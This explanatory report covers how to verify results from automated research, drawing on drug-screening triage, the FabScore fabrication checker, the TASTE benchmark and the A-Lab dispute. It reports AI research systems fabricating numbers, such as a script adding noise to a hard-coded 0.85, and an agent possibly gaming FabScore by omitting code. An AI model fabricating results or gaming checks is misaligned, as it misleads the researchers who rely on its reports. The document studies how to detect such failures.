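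The comparison with people used 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so is somewhat inflated by the winner's curse. The study shows that a long automated search beats a single human proposal, but not how the agents would compare with a researcher who had the same number of attempts.

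The check for side effects was much weaker than the tests of the gains. A method failed only if its score on a general ability, such as math or following instructions, dropped by more than chance could explain. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Every method passed, although scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If the changes were only noise, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. Some of the ten share a starting model, which makes this a little less unlikely, but the methods very probably did some harm.

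In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been optimizing its Petri scores throughout, so the 65% is also a search score and still needs to be checked with an independent measurement.

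## Filters and automated reviewers that flag suspect results

Orthogonal assays take time and money, so screening teams also use a much cheaper check that needs no experiment. A program compares each hit's chemical structure with a list of patterns that have caused trouble before and flags the matches. The Rtt109 team removed about half of its hits this way. Language models can do something similar for AI-written research by reading a paper or proposal and flagging what looks wrong.

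### Six screens and 480 alerts

The best-known patterns are the alerts for pan-assay interference compounds (PAINS), which contain chemical groups associated with false activity in many assays. According to Monash Lens' *Phantom PAINS unmasked*, the chemist Jonathan Baell began looking for them at a medical research institute in Melbourne after several colleagues had spent up to three years trying unsuccessfully to turn promising hits into drugs.

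Baell and Holloway (2010), in *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)*, started from six of their institute's screens of the same library of 93,212 compounds. Each screen looked for compounds that stop two proteins from binding to each other, using AlphaScreen, a technology in which pairs of tiny beads give off light while the proteins hold them together. An inhibitor dims the light by separating the beads, but a compound can also dim it by absorbing the light or reacting with the proteins.

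A compound that blocks all six unrelated pairs of proteins probably does not do so by fitting each of them. Baell and Holloway therefore counted how many screens each compound hit. They called a compound problematic if it hit at least four and had a strong effect in one or two of those. To avoid setting the cutoff too low, they used a kind of positive control, a compound that hit four of the six screens but that chemists later turned into a potent, specific inhibitor of another protein. Their rule does not flag this compound. They acknowledged that they knew of no less arbitrary way to choose a cutoff.

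They then sorted the 362 compounds that had hit every screen into about 30 chemical families, wrote a pattern for each and searched the whole library for matches. For each pattern, they compared the number of matching compounds that hit two or more screens with the number that hit none. This ratio was 11% for the library as a whole, 8% for compounds with an ordinary amide group and 41% for rhodanines, a family that turns up in many hit lists. They aimed for at least 30% and kept rewriting and adding patterns until they had covered every problematic compound. The comparison also cleared some suspected groups, such as the 2-alkenylfurans, which were common among the worst compounds but turned out to be harmless by themselves.

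The result was 480 patterns, which flagged 8,085 compounds.

| Screens hit | Compounds in the library | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 362 | 362 |
| 5 | 785 | 785 |
| 4 | 915 | 724 |
| 3 | 1,220 | 552 |
| 2 | 4,689 | 1,104 |
| 1 | 12,077 | 1,372 |
| 0 | 73,164 | 3,186 |

About 44% of the flagged compounds had hit two or more screens, compared with 5% of the rest. But 39% of the flagged compounds had hit no screens. These figures also overstate how well the filters work, because Baell and Holloway tuned the patterns on the same data, much as an agent tunes its program on the validation set.

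A later screen with a different light measurement gave a fairer test of the filters. Fifty hits from the old library passed both a retest and a second kind of assay. The filters flagged 40 of these hits (80%), compared with about 9% of the whole library. Baell and Holloway concluded that most of the 40 were probably artifacts that react with proteins or stick to them, but they did not report experiments to confirm this.

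Data from another laboratory support this. In the Rtt109 screen, Dahlin and colleagues found that the filters flagged 6% of the library but 24% of the active compounds, so a flagged compound was about five times as likely to be active as an unflagged one. Still, 97% of the flagged compounds were inactive.

### The dispute over the alerts

Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha (2017), in *Phantom PAINS*, tested the alerts against the PubChem database and pointed out that 328 of the 480 were each based on four or fewer compounds. If four compounds with a pattern all misbehave, the true rate for that pattern could still be as low as 47% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With only one compound, it could be as low as 5%. These small families are even weaker evidence because Baell and Holloway had searched for patterns that would cover the bad compounds.

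Capuzzi and colleagues also found that 97% of the flagged compounds in PubChem were infrequent hitters, and that 87 approved drugs carried an alert.

The 97% of flagged compounds that rarely hit anything are less damaging to the case for the filter than they sound, because a screener applies it to compounds that have just hit something. In the Rtt109 library, nearly all flagged compounds were inactive, yet flagged compounds still made up far more than their share of the hits. Capuzzi and colleagues also found that flagged compounds were not generally more active than others across PubChem's assays, which is harder to answer. One possible reason is concentration. Baell and Holloway screened at 25 to 50 micromolar, which is fairly high, and a compound that interferes at that level may do nothing in a more dilute assay. If so, the alerts don't apply to every assay, although the "pan" in PAINS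 implies that they do.

Baell and Holloway reported in 2010 that their filters flagged 5% of 1,808 launched drugs. They flagged 4.6% to 11.6% of the compounds sold by nine suppliers, depending on the supplier. Drugs therefore carry alerts about as often as compounds from the suppliers with the lowest rates, and an alert doesn't rule a compound out as a medicine. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found alerts in 12 drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. All 12 matched a shorter list of 13 patterns that Baell later published with Willem Nissink, so a filter that kept only the best-supported alerts would still have flagged them. But an approved drug has passed years of tests that a new screening hit has not, and a group that is harmless in one drug may cause problems in another compound.

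Baell and Nissink replied to the critics in *Seven Year Itch* (2017), a guide to using the filters properly. They agreed that it is dangerous to let software discard compounds automatically, and they described the limits of the original data. The library behind the alerts had been stripped of many reactive groups, such as epoxides and aldehydes, before the first screen, so a compound that matches no alert can still be an artifact. The alerts also differ in how well they are supported. Baell and Holloway had named only about ten chemical families as PAINS with any confidence, and they suspected that one common family, the tertiary anilines, interfered mainly with AlphaScreen. Running all 480 patterns as one filter ignores these differences.

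Both sides agree that a flag alone is not conclusive and should be followed by an experiment. Capuzzi and colleagues recommend orthogonal experiments before anyone labels a compound a PAIN. *Biology must develop herd immunity against bad-actor molecules* reports that eight American Chemical Society journals began in 2017 to require at least two different assays for a flagged compound (Monash Lens counts nine journals). The Chemical Probes Portal's *Toxicophores and PAINS Alerts* describes these chemical features as potential alerts to take into consideration.

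Baell has since worked on a more direct test. Hu and colleagues offer a set of more than 100 known nuisance compounds that a team can run through its own assay. If compounds of one type produce a signal, the team learns which kind of interference that assay is prone to, instead of having to guess from chemical structures.

Research teams could write similar alerts for agents, for example to flag any edit to the timer, the random seed or the data-loading code. This is an inference, and the dispute over PAINS is a reason for caution. A team that has seen four such edits fail has about as much evidence as there was for most of the 480 PAINS alerts.

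### Tracing reported numbers to the code

An automated check of a finished paper can do more than match patterns, because it can run the code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, describe a system that does this for AI-written papers. (This is a different group from the one that studied the ten alignment failures.)

FabScore first has a coding agent list every number in the paper's tables and results section, along with the labels of its figures. Each becomes a separate claim. The agent then reads the code and any saved logs and looks for contradictions, such as a table that gives one value where the log has another. If reading doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the experiment. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

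- **Verified**: the code or its output supports the claim.
- **Data fabrication**: the code uses different data from what the paper describes.
- **Experiment fabrication**: the code does not carry out the procedure in the paper.
- **Result fabrication**: the reported number differs from what the code produced.
- **No code files**: the agent found no relevant code.
- **Insufficient evidence**: there is some code, but too little to decide.

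The word "fabrication" covers honest mistakes, such as bugs and wrongly coded formulas, but some cases are hard to see as mistakes. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. Its script never measured this and instead added random noise to the number 0.85, so a retest with new seeds would have confirmed the result every time.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues used FabScore to check 6,978 claims in 144 papers. Three automated research systems wrote 90 of them, and the other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. FabScore verified half of the claims, labeled 21.2% as fabricated and left 28.8% undecided. The fabricated share ranged from 0.4% for the newest system, FARS, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, which had no existing code to start from. FabScore found at least one fabrication in 38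 of the 54 conference papers, including 16 of the 27 accepted.

Six AI researchers then reviewed the fabrications that FabScore had reported in 30 papers. They agreed with 142 of 144 (98.6% precision) when the agent was Claude Code and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it was Codex. The reviewers could see FabScore's verdict and explanation while they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree.

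Precision measures how often a flag is right, but not how many fabrications the system misses. Nobody measured the misses, because that would have meant searching every paper by hand. The two agents' results give a rough limit. Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers, so if both agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications in them. A team could measure the misses by planting known faults in sound papers and counting how many the checker finds, much as a screener runs nuisance compounds through an assay as controls.

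The less precise agent may be more useful if a person follows up each flag, but it would be a poor choice for automatic rejection. Codex raised 67 false alarms in 30 papers, more than two per paper on average, so a rule that rejects any paper with a flagged number could reject many sound ones.

The conference's AI reviewers, which read only the text of the papers, had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore found there. When they caught one, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that a language model judged AI-written papers no better than chance until it also had the logs and code.

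A "verified" verdict means only that the paper matches its code. The search step in the Hearthstone project produced a 23.6-point gain when the agents ran it, so FabScore would probably have verified that number, even though the search had access to future cards. Results that depend on leakage or weak baselines can pass for the same reason.

### Asking a model which idea is better

Some teams would like to use AI models earlier, to choose which ideas deserve an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this for AI safety research. The test has 92 pairs of research proposals, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

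Researchers often disagree about proposals, so building the answer key took some care. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Preferences held with strong confidence after discussion matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

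The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. With 92 pairs, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 5 points, so if all 19 models' choices had nothing to do with the experts', the highest score would still be expected to be about 60%. Because of this winner's curse, Fable's 60% alone can't show that it has any judgment of this kind. Its result may not be pure luck, though, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it also improved in a second format.

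Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs, or about three more correct.

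Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a score has to be below about 40% to be reliably worse than guessing, so even the lowest result, about 41%, doesn't show that a model does worse than chance.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. More time might well raise both scores. A deeper problem is that the answer key records which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points when it disagreed with them.

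### How many sound results a filter rejects

A filter can catch more bad work simply by rejecting more of everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared LLaMA-3.3-70B's verdicts on research proposals with experts' judgments. With a standard prompt, the model caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and rejected none of the sound ones. With a prompt that told it to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected 25.6% of the sound ones.

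What those error rates mean for a team depends on how much of its list is sound to begin with. If a list has S sound and U unsound results, and the filter rejects a share f of the sound ones and c of the unsound ones, then

share of rejected results that are sound = f × S / (f × S + c × U).

The table applies the aggressive prompt's rates to lists of 100 results. The rates come from proposals and a single model, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

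| Sound results in the list | Sound results rejected | Unsound results rejected | Share of rejects that are sound | Share of survivors that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 50.0 | 5% | 16% |
| 25 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 13% | 36% |
| 50 | 12.8 | 27.8 | 32% | 63% |
| 90 | 23.0 | 5.6 | 81% | 94% |

The filter rejects about a quarter of the sound results, whatever the quality of the list. On a list with few sound results, it therefore rejects few good results and many bad ones. When more than about 68% of the list is sound, most of the results it rejects are sound.

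False rejections also accumulate as filters are added. A team that runs ten automated checks, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of sound results, loses about 40% of its sound results if the errors are independent.

The loss is much smaller if a flag leads to a test. In the second row, the filter flags about 48 results, about six of them sound. An orthogonal test that passes 80% of real gains would recover about five of those six. The team has to run about 48 tests it might have hoped to avoid, a tradeoff the chemistry journals also accepted when they asked for a second assay.

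### What machine-readable signs can measure

Other proposals use automated checks not only to catch errors but also to decide which research deserves attention. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues against this and separates integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. An integrity filter checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its citations exist and its code reproduces its numbers. FabScore is mostly a check of this kind. An epistemic filter rates the value of the work by signs such as replication, preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) or robustness to different analysis choices. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on automated review that link detectable signs to research quality, and found that many shift from one kind of filtering to the other.

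Passing an integrity check is necessary for good work but not sufficient. Hullman argues that epistemic signs such as replication are neither necessary nor sufficient. A false result can replicate reliably, and Hullman's examples from machine learning are leaked test data and poorly tuned baselines. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small or too noisy. Robustness has a similar problem. A result that holds in 80 of 100 alternative analyses isn't therefore 80% likely to be true, because someone chose the analyses and they may all share one fault.

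Hullman shows with a worked example that how useful a signal is depends on the question. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculated how much two signals, an exact replication and statistical significance, would improve a reviewer's decisions. Both helped in judging how large an effect was relative to its noise, but not in judging whether the effect pointed in the right direction.

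Hullman also objects that any filter leads researchers to put effort into producing the signs it rewards, at the expense of other work. A rule that favors gains across every test condition might have discouraged early work on language models, whose gains were uneven. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't remove the problem, since busy reviewers tend to rely on what the system shows them. Some researchers want to ban AI reviews until someone shows that authors can't game them. Hullman thinks any such system can be gamed, and asks developers to state what a check detects, what it is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, and how it could fail.

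This argument is about journals and conferences, which have to judge what science is worth doing. A team checking its own agent's results only needs to know whether a particular gain is real, and replication and robustness tests are much better suited to that. The point about incentives applies more strongly to agents, though, because an agent can adapt to a check far faster than a scientific field can. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest using FabScore's fabrication rate as a training signal, so that research systems learn to fabricate less. An agent trained that way might learn to write more honest code, but it could also lower its fabrication rate by leaving the code out, since FabScore counts a claim without code as unverifiable, not fabricated.

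## The A-Lab dispute over materials made by a self-driving laboratory

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders and uses software to judge whether each attempt worked. It is run by Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. A group of outside chemists concluded that it had made no new ones. In January 2026, the team corrected the paper and changed "novel" in its title to "inorganic".

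A-Lab's search, its test of success and the published claim all depended on one kind of measurement. Drug screeners would recognize much of this dispute, although the comparison with hit triage is an inference.

### How the lab works

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of known compounds and compounds that exist only as calculations. It chose compounds that the database marked as theoretical and predicted to be stable, or nearly stable, against breaking down into other compounds. It then dropped any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in a dataset that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. The final targets were those whose starting materials were easy to get.

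To make such a compound, chemists usually mix powders and heat them. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures found known materials similar to each target and suggested the kinds of starting powders used to make them, in up to five recipes per target. Another model suggested the temperature. Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the mixture and heated it in a furnace for four hours. They then ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

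Two programs analyzed the scan. The first was a neural network, trained separately for each target on simulated scans of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. It picked out the compounds most likely to be in the sample. The second adjusted the details of those compounds' structures until the calculated scan matched the measured one as closely as possible, which also gave each compound's share of the sample by weight.

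If no recipe yielded more than 50% of the target, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposed new ones. It first tried the same powders at a temperature 300 °C lower to see which intermediate compounds formed. It then looked for starting powders that would avoid intermediates that left too little energy to drive the final step. For CaFe2P2O9, the first route left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for that step. The algorithm found another that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. It improved the recipes for nine targets, including six that the initial recipes had not produced at all.

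### What an X-ray scan can show

The atoms in a crystal repeat in regular layers. X-rays reflected from neighboring layers reinforce each other only at certain angles θ, given by Bragg's law:

n × λ = 2 × d × sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and n is a whole number. A scan of a powder, called a diffraction pattern, is therefore a series of peaks at different angles. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms. Their heights also depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

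Analysts usually interpret a pattern by Rietveld refinement, the method that the A-Lab's second program automated. They propose one or more structures, calculate the pattern those would produce, and adjust details such as the spacing until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit shows that the proposed structure could have produced the pattern, but other structures may fit just as well.

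Compositional disorder makes this harder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same positions. In other crystals, two metals alternate in a fixed arrangement. The diffraction pattern of a compound's ordered version may have extra peaks, or peaks of different heights, compared with the disordered version. But if the two metals have nearly the same number of electrons, as tin and antimony do, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the two versions are hard to distinguish.

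The calculations behind the Materials Project put one whole atom in each position, so the database contains only ordered structures. It can therefore list a compound as theoretical even if chemists have known a disordered version of it for decades.

### The critics' case

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticized the analysis on X. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed a fuller study, according to Chemistry World (2024). The resulting paper was *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

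Leeman and colleagues examined 43 compounds, the lab's 41 and two that the A-Lab team had made by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand. By the lab's own analysis, the target made up less than half of the sample in seven cases. Leeman and colleagues classified the problems in the other 36, some of which had more than one problem.

| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
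| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is already in the ICSD, the main database of known crystal structures | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these problems. It was CaFe2P2O9, the compound whose recipe ARROWS3 had improved.

In one example of a poor fit, the A-Lab's model for Ba2ZrSnO6 left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were leftover starting powders, and the others were a barium tin oxide (44% of the sample) and a known disordered compound of barium, tin, zirconium and oxygen (21%).

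Mg3NiO4 shows the problem with disorder. The predicted compound has magnesium and nickel in fixed positions, which should produce a peak at about 21.1°, and the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and the A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. The nickel share of the metal atoms is then

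(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

close to the 25% in the recipe. The sample was almost certainly an ordinary mixture of the two oxides. (The team had made this one by hand, and the structure file it published with the paper was in fact disordered.)

For other compounds, the scan could not have settled the question. The ordered and disordered versions of MgTi2NiO6 have peaks at the same angles, with only slight differences in height. In terms of probability,

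odds after the scan = odds before × P(pattern if ordered) / P(pattern if disordered).

When both versions predict nearly the same pattern, the ratio is close to 1 and the scan barely changes the odds. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known compound is then the better explanation. For MgV4Cu3O14, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

Five of the claimed compounds contained lead and antimony, plus a third metal such as tin or iron. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. The compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that Leeman and colleagues trace back to ancient Egypt.

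The critics did not class the fit as very poor for 16 of the 24 compounds with no evidence of order. Improving the fitting software would therefore not have been enough to fix these claims.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the lab's project had produced three of its 58 targets, or 5%. Other researchers had already published all three, between 2021 and 2023, so none was a new discovery. One of the three was also among the compounds the team had made by hand.

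The critics' analysis also has limits. They did not have the raw measurements, so they recovered them by tracing the published graphs, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive. For many of the 43 compounds, they named possible known materials without a full refinement. They also left open whether a different recipe could produce the ordered versions. But they mainly argue that the evidence did not support the claims, and a plausible known alternative is enough to show that.

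Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was "worthy of high-level publication". But she agreed that the software had mistaken substituted versions of the same compound for new ones, and said that for now a knowledgeable person has to work out what the lab has made.

### Ceder's reply and the correction

Ceder replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He posted additional data and argued that it confirmed the lab had made the compounds. He also wrote that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

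According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new data supported the claim that the samples contained the right ingredients. That is useful but doesn't resolve the main objection, because a disordered compound can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the ordered one. So can a mixture of unreacted starting powders, if the measurement averages over the whole sample.

The correction followed on January 19, 2026, more than two years after publication. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reported re-analyzing the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed the lab's conclusion for 36 of the 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could also explain their patterns. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis.

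The notice starts from 40 successes because the team had also removed Zn2Cr3FeO8, which it had mistakenly included in the training data. Chemists had reported a disordered compound with the same composition in 1970.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 (71%) | Everything the 2023 paper credited to the lab alone |
| 43 of 58 (74%) | The 41, plus two made by hand from failed samples |
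| 40 of 57 (70%) | The 41 without Zn2Cr3FeO8 |
| 36 of 57 (63%) | The 40 without the four inconclusive compounds |
| 38 of 57 (67%) | The 36, plus the two made by hand |

The original count is therefore 41 for the lab and 43 for the whole project. Some accounts give a success rate of 78% for the 43, but that rate leaves out three targets whose predicted stability the team considered unreliable. The corrected paper's one-line summary still has the old 41 of 58. The 36 compounds in the critics' table are a different set from the 36 in the correction. The correction's set can include samples with less than half of the target and excludes the two compounds made by hand.

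The correction reports 36 successes and the critique reports three, but much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. In the corrected paper, a disordered version of the target counts as a success if it has the same composition and basic structure. By that rule, Mg3NiO4 still counts as made, whereas Leeman and colleagues count it as a known mixture. They argue that disorder matters because it can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

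The two also differ on how much of the target a sample must contain. The re-analysis tested whether the target was present, and the corrected paper acknowledges that many samples contain prominent byproducts. In the critics' fit for Ba2ZrSnO6, 21% of the sample was a disordered compound with the target's composition. That might count as present, but it is far below the 50% at which the lab stopped looking for better recipes.

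Some of the disagreement is factual. Leeman and colleagues explained several patterns entirely by other known materials, whereas the A-Lab team says in its corrected paper that none of its 36 patterns has a satisfactory fit without the target. The team had the original data, while the critics had only data traced from graphs. That is a reason to trust the team's fits more, but the team was judging its own results. New measurements of the samples would best settle these cases.

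### The missing checks

The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction both to guide its search and to confirm its results. A drug screener would check a positive reading with an orthogonal assay, one based on a different method. The A-Lab could have used neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that scatter X-rays similarly. Chemists had already used it to show that nickel is partly ordered in compounds similar to some of the A-Lab's targets. The A-Lab could also have measured the elements in individual grains under an electron microscope, which can distinguish a single compound from a mixture.

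The corrected paper suggests that future laboratories add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Some automated laboratories already combine methods. In the *Peer Review File* for *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, a 2024 paper from another group, a referee describes workflows that use both mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by their response to a magnetic field.

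Repeating the syntheses would not have helped much, because the same ambiguous patterns probably recurred across recipes, as artifacts do in a drug screen. The share of recipes counted as producing their target fell from 37% of 355 in the original paper to 30% of 353 in the corrected one, a loss of about 24 recipes. The team had dropped only five compounds, so each inconclusive compound had probably passed with several different recipes.

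The manual re-analysis was closer to running a second scorer on saved outputs. It could catch mistakes by the A-Lab's software, and it found four compounds for which the software had been too confident. But it used the same scans, so it could not recover information missing from them.

The team could have run a simple control before the robots mixed any powder. For each target, it could have calculated the diffraction patterns of the ordered compound and the disordered version, then checked whether the software could tell them apart given the noise in a real scan. Drug screeners do much the same when they compare an assay's positive and negative controls before a screen. For MgTi2NiO6, the two patterns would have been nearly identical, and the team would have known that it needed another method. For MgV4Cu3O14, the comparison would have shown that the scan had to start below 9.3°.

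Leeman and colleagues also criticize the A-Lab's analysis for looking mainly for evidence that the target was present. The known materials that could have formed from the same powders are like a baseline in machine learning. To support a claim of a new material, the target has to explain the data better than the best explanation that uses only known materials, and the analyst has to put as much effort into fitting that explanation as into fitting the target. The corrected paper describes such a check, in which the team looked for known compounds that could explain each pattern. If the team had done this before publication, it would probably have found the four inconclusive cases itself.

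### New to whom

The original paper stated that, to the team's knowledge, no one had reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of "the same or closely related compositions for many targets". The team had checked three sources, each incomplete or easy to search incorrectly. The Materials Project leaves out disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many of them. For example, the ICSD doesn't list a disordered MgCuP2O7 that chemists described in 1990.

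Chemists also write the same composition in different ways. One target was Ba9Ca3La4(Fe4O15)2, and the ICSD has an entry for Ba4.5Ca1.5La2Fe4O15, which is the same formula divided by two. A search that compared formulas as text would miss the match.

"New to the prediction platform" is a weaker claim than the one most readers took from the paper, but it still describes a held-out test, because the recipe models had to propose ways to make targets that were not in their training data. Their recipes produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds without ARROWS3. In the paper's results, recipes also worked more often when the training data included a very similar material. If the data included disordered relatives of some targets, those targets were easier than unfamiliar compounds would have been.

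The re-analysis therefore supports the A-Lab's ability to make powders. Under the corrected definition of success, the lab's software was right about at least 36 of the 40 compounds it reported, and the robots ran about 21 recipes a day with little help. The re-analysis does not support the team's claim to have discovered dozens of materials, which the team has withdrawn. The ability to make powders may be enough for someone who wants to automate routine synthesis, but someone who wants a new battery material needs a discovery.

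The A-Lab is still running. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that it works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher and that a custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. In its battery work, the lab also measures how well a sample conducts ions, which tests whether the material is useful but not whether it is new.

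People would need to analyze closely only the compounds that a team plans to announce. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyze everything it makes, but the original run tested 355 recipes and claimed 41 compounds, or about 2.4 a day. Scans alone could have guided the search, as a primary assay does, and the team could have saved slower measurements and a proper literature search for those 41.

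## Ordering the checks, and where screening is a poor guide

The A-Lab could have ordered its checks as most drug screens do, starting with cheap checks that remove many false results and ending with expensive independent tests, when few candidates remain.

### Why the cheap checks go first

Suppose a team has two checks. Check A costs a per candidate and rejects a share r of the list, while check B costs b and rejects a share s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r) × b per candidate, because only the survivors go on to B. Running B first costs b + (1 − s) × a. A should therefore go first when

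a / r < b / s,

which means that it costs less per candidate rejected. The same candidates survive in either order, so only the cost changes.

In the example of 700 changes, the first test left about 72 hits, 11 of them real. If testing one change during the search took one unit of compute, the search took 700 units. Suppose a retest takes 1 unit, a set of counter-screens 2, and an orthogonal test, such as a full-length training run, 20. The counter-screens catch 90% of artifacts and wrongly reject 10% of real gains. The orthogonal test passes 80% of real gains and 10% of false ones. These inputs are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

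| Order of the checks | Cost (units) |
|---|---|
| Retest, counter-screens, orthogonal test | 376 |
| Counter-screens, retest, orthogonal test | 428 |
| Retest, orthogonal test, counter-screens | 751 |
| Orthogonal test, retest, counter-screens | 1,469 |

In the best order, the checks cost about half as much as the search. Starting with the orthogonal test makes the checks four times as expensive and produces the same list of about seven changes.

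The best order depends on the prices, though. In this example, the orthogonal test should come before the counter-screens if it costs less than about 2.2 units. The Rtt109 team similarly concluded that running its antibody assay earlier might have been cheaper.

*Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* describes a screen of 18,098 compounds for drugs against Chagas disease. The screen produced 372 hits, a high rate that the team attributed partly to compounds interfering with the assay's luciferase. Before measuring dose–response curves, the team retested all 372 in the original assay and in a counter-screen for this interference. This left 180 compounds, so the team had about half as many curves to measure.

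The GPX1 and GPX4 team in *Development of an assay pipeline* worked in a different order. It measured fresh samples of all 377 hits at 11 concentrations each. Of these, 215 responded again, and the team dropped 44 that worked only at the highest concentration. It tested for compounds that block glutathione reductase only after this. Checking for them earlier, at one concentration, might have avoided measuring some of the hits at all 11.

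Some orthogonal tests are too slow to run on a long list of hits. *Using Microscale Thermophoresis to Characterize Hits from High-Throughput Screening* describes one used at the European Lead Factory, a drug-screening partnership, which detects binding from how molecules move in a temperature gradient. The team usually groups hits by chemical structure and tests representatives of each group, plus some interesting compounds that fit no group, which cuts the list to the low hundreds. It also tried a faster version that tests each compound at a single concentration, but worried about the high rates of false positives and false negatives. A machine-learning team could similarly group an agent's edits by how they are supposed to work and test one or two from each group.

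### The whole procedure

The checks for a research agent's results would run roughly in the following order, which is inferred from the resources each check requires and from screening practice.

1. Before the search, the team reruns the baseline to measure the noise, checks that the benchmark can detect a small known improvement, and sets aside data for the final test.
2. It writes down how many runs each check will get and what a change must score to pass.
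3. After the search, software and a person go through the code changes and logs and flag anything suspicious, such as an edit to the scorer. This takes no training runs.
4. The team reruns the hits with new seeds and leaves the original scores out of the average.
5. It runs the counter-screens, starting with the cheapest. Rescoring saved outputs with a second scorer costs almost nothing, but tuning the baseline as hard as the agent's method can double the computing bill.
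6. If it wants to publish an idea or use it elsewhere, it has someone write a fresh implementation from a description.
7. The remaining changes take the orthogonal test once, on data that the search never used.

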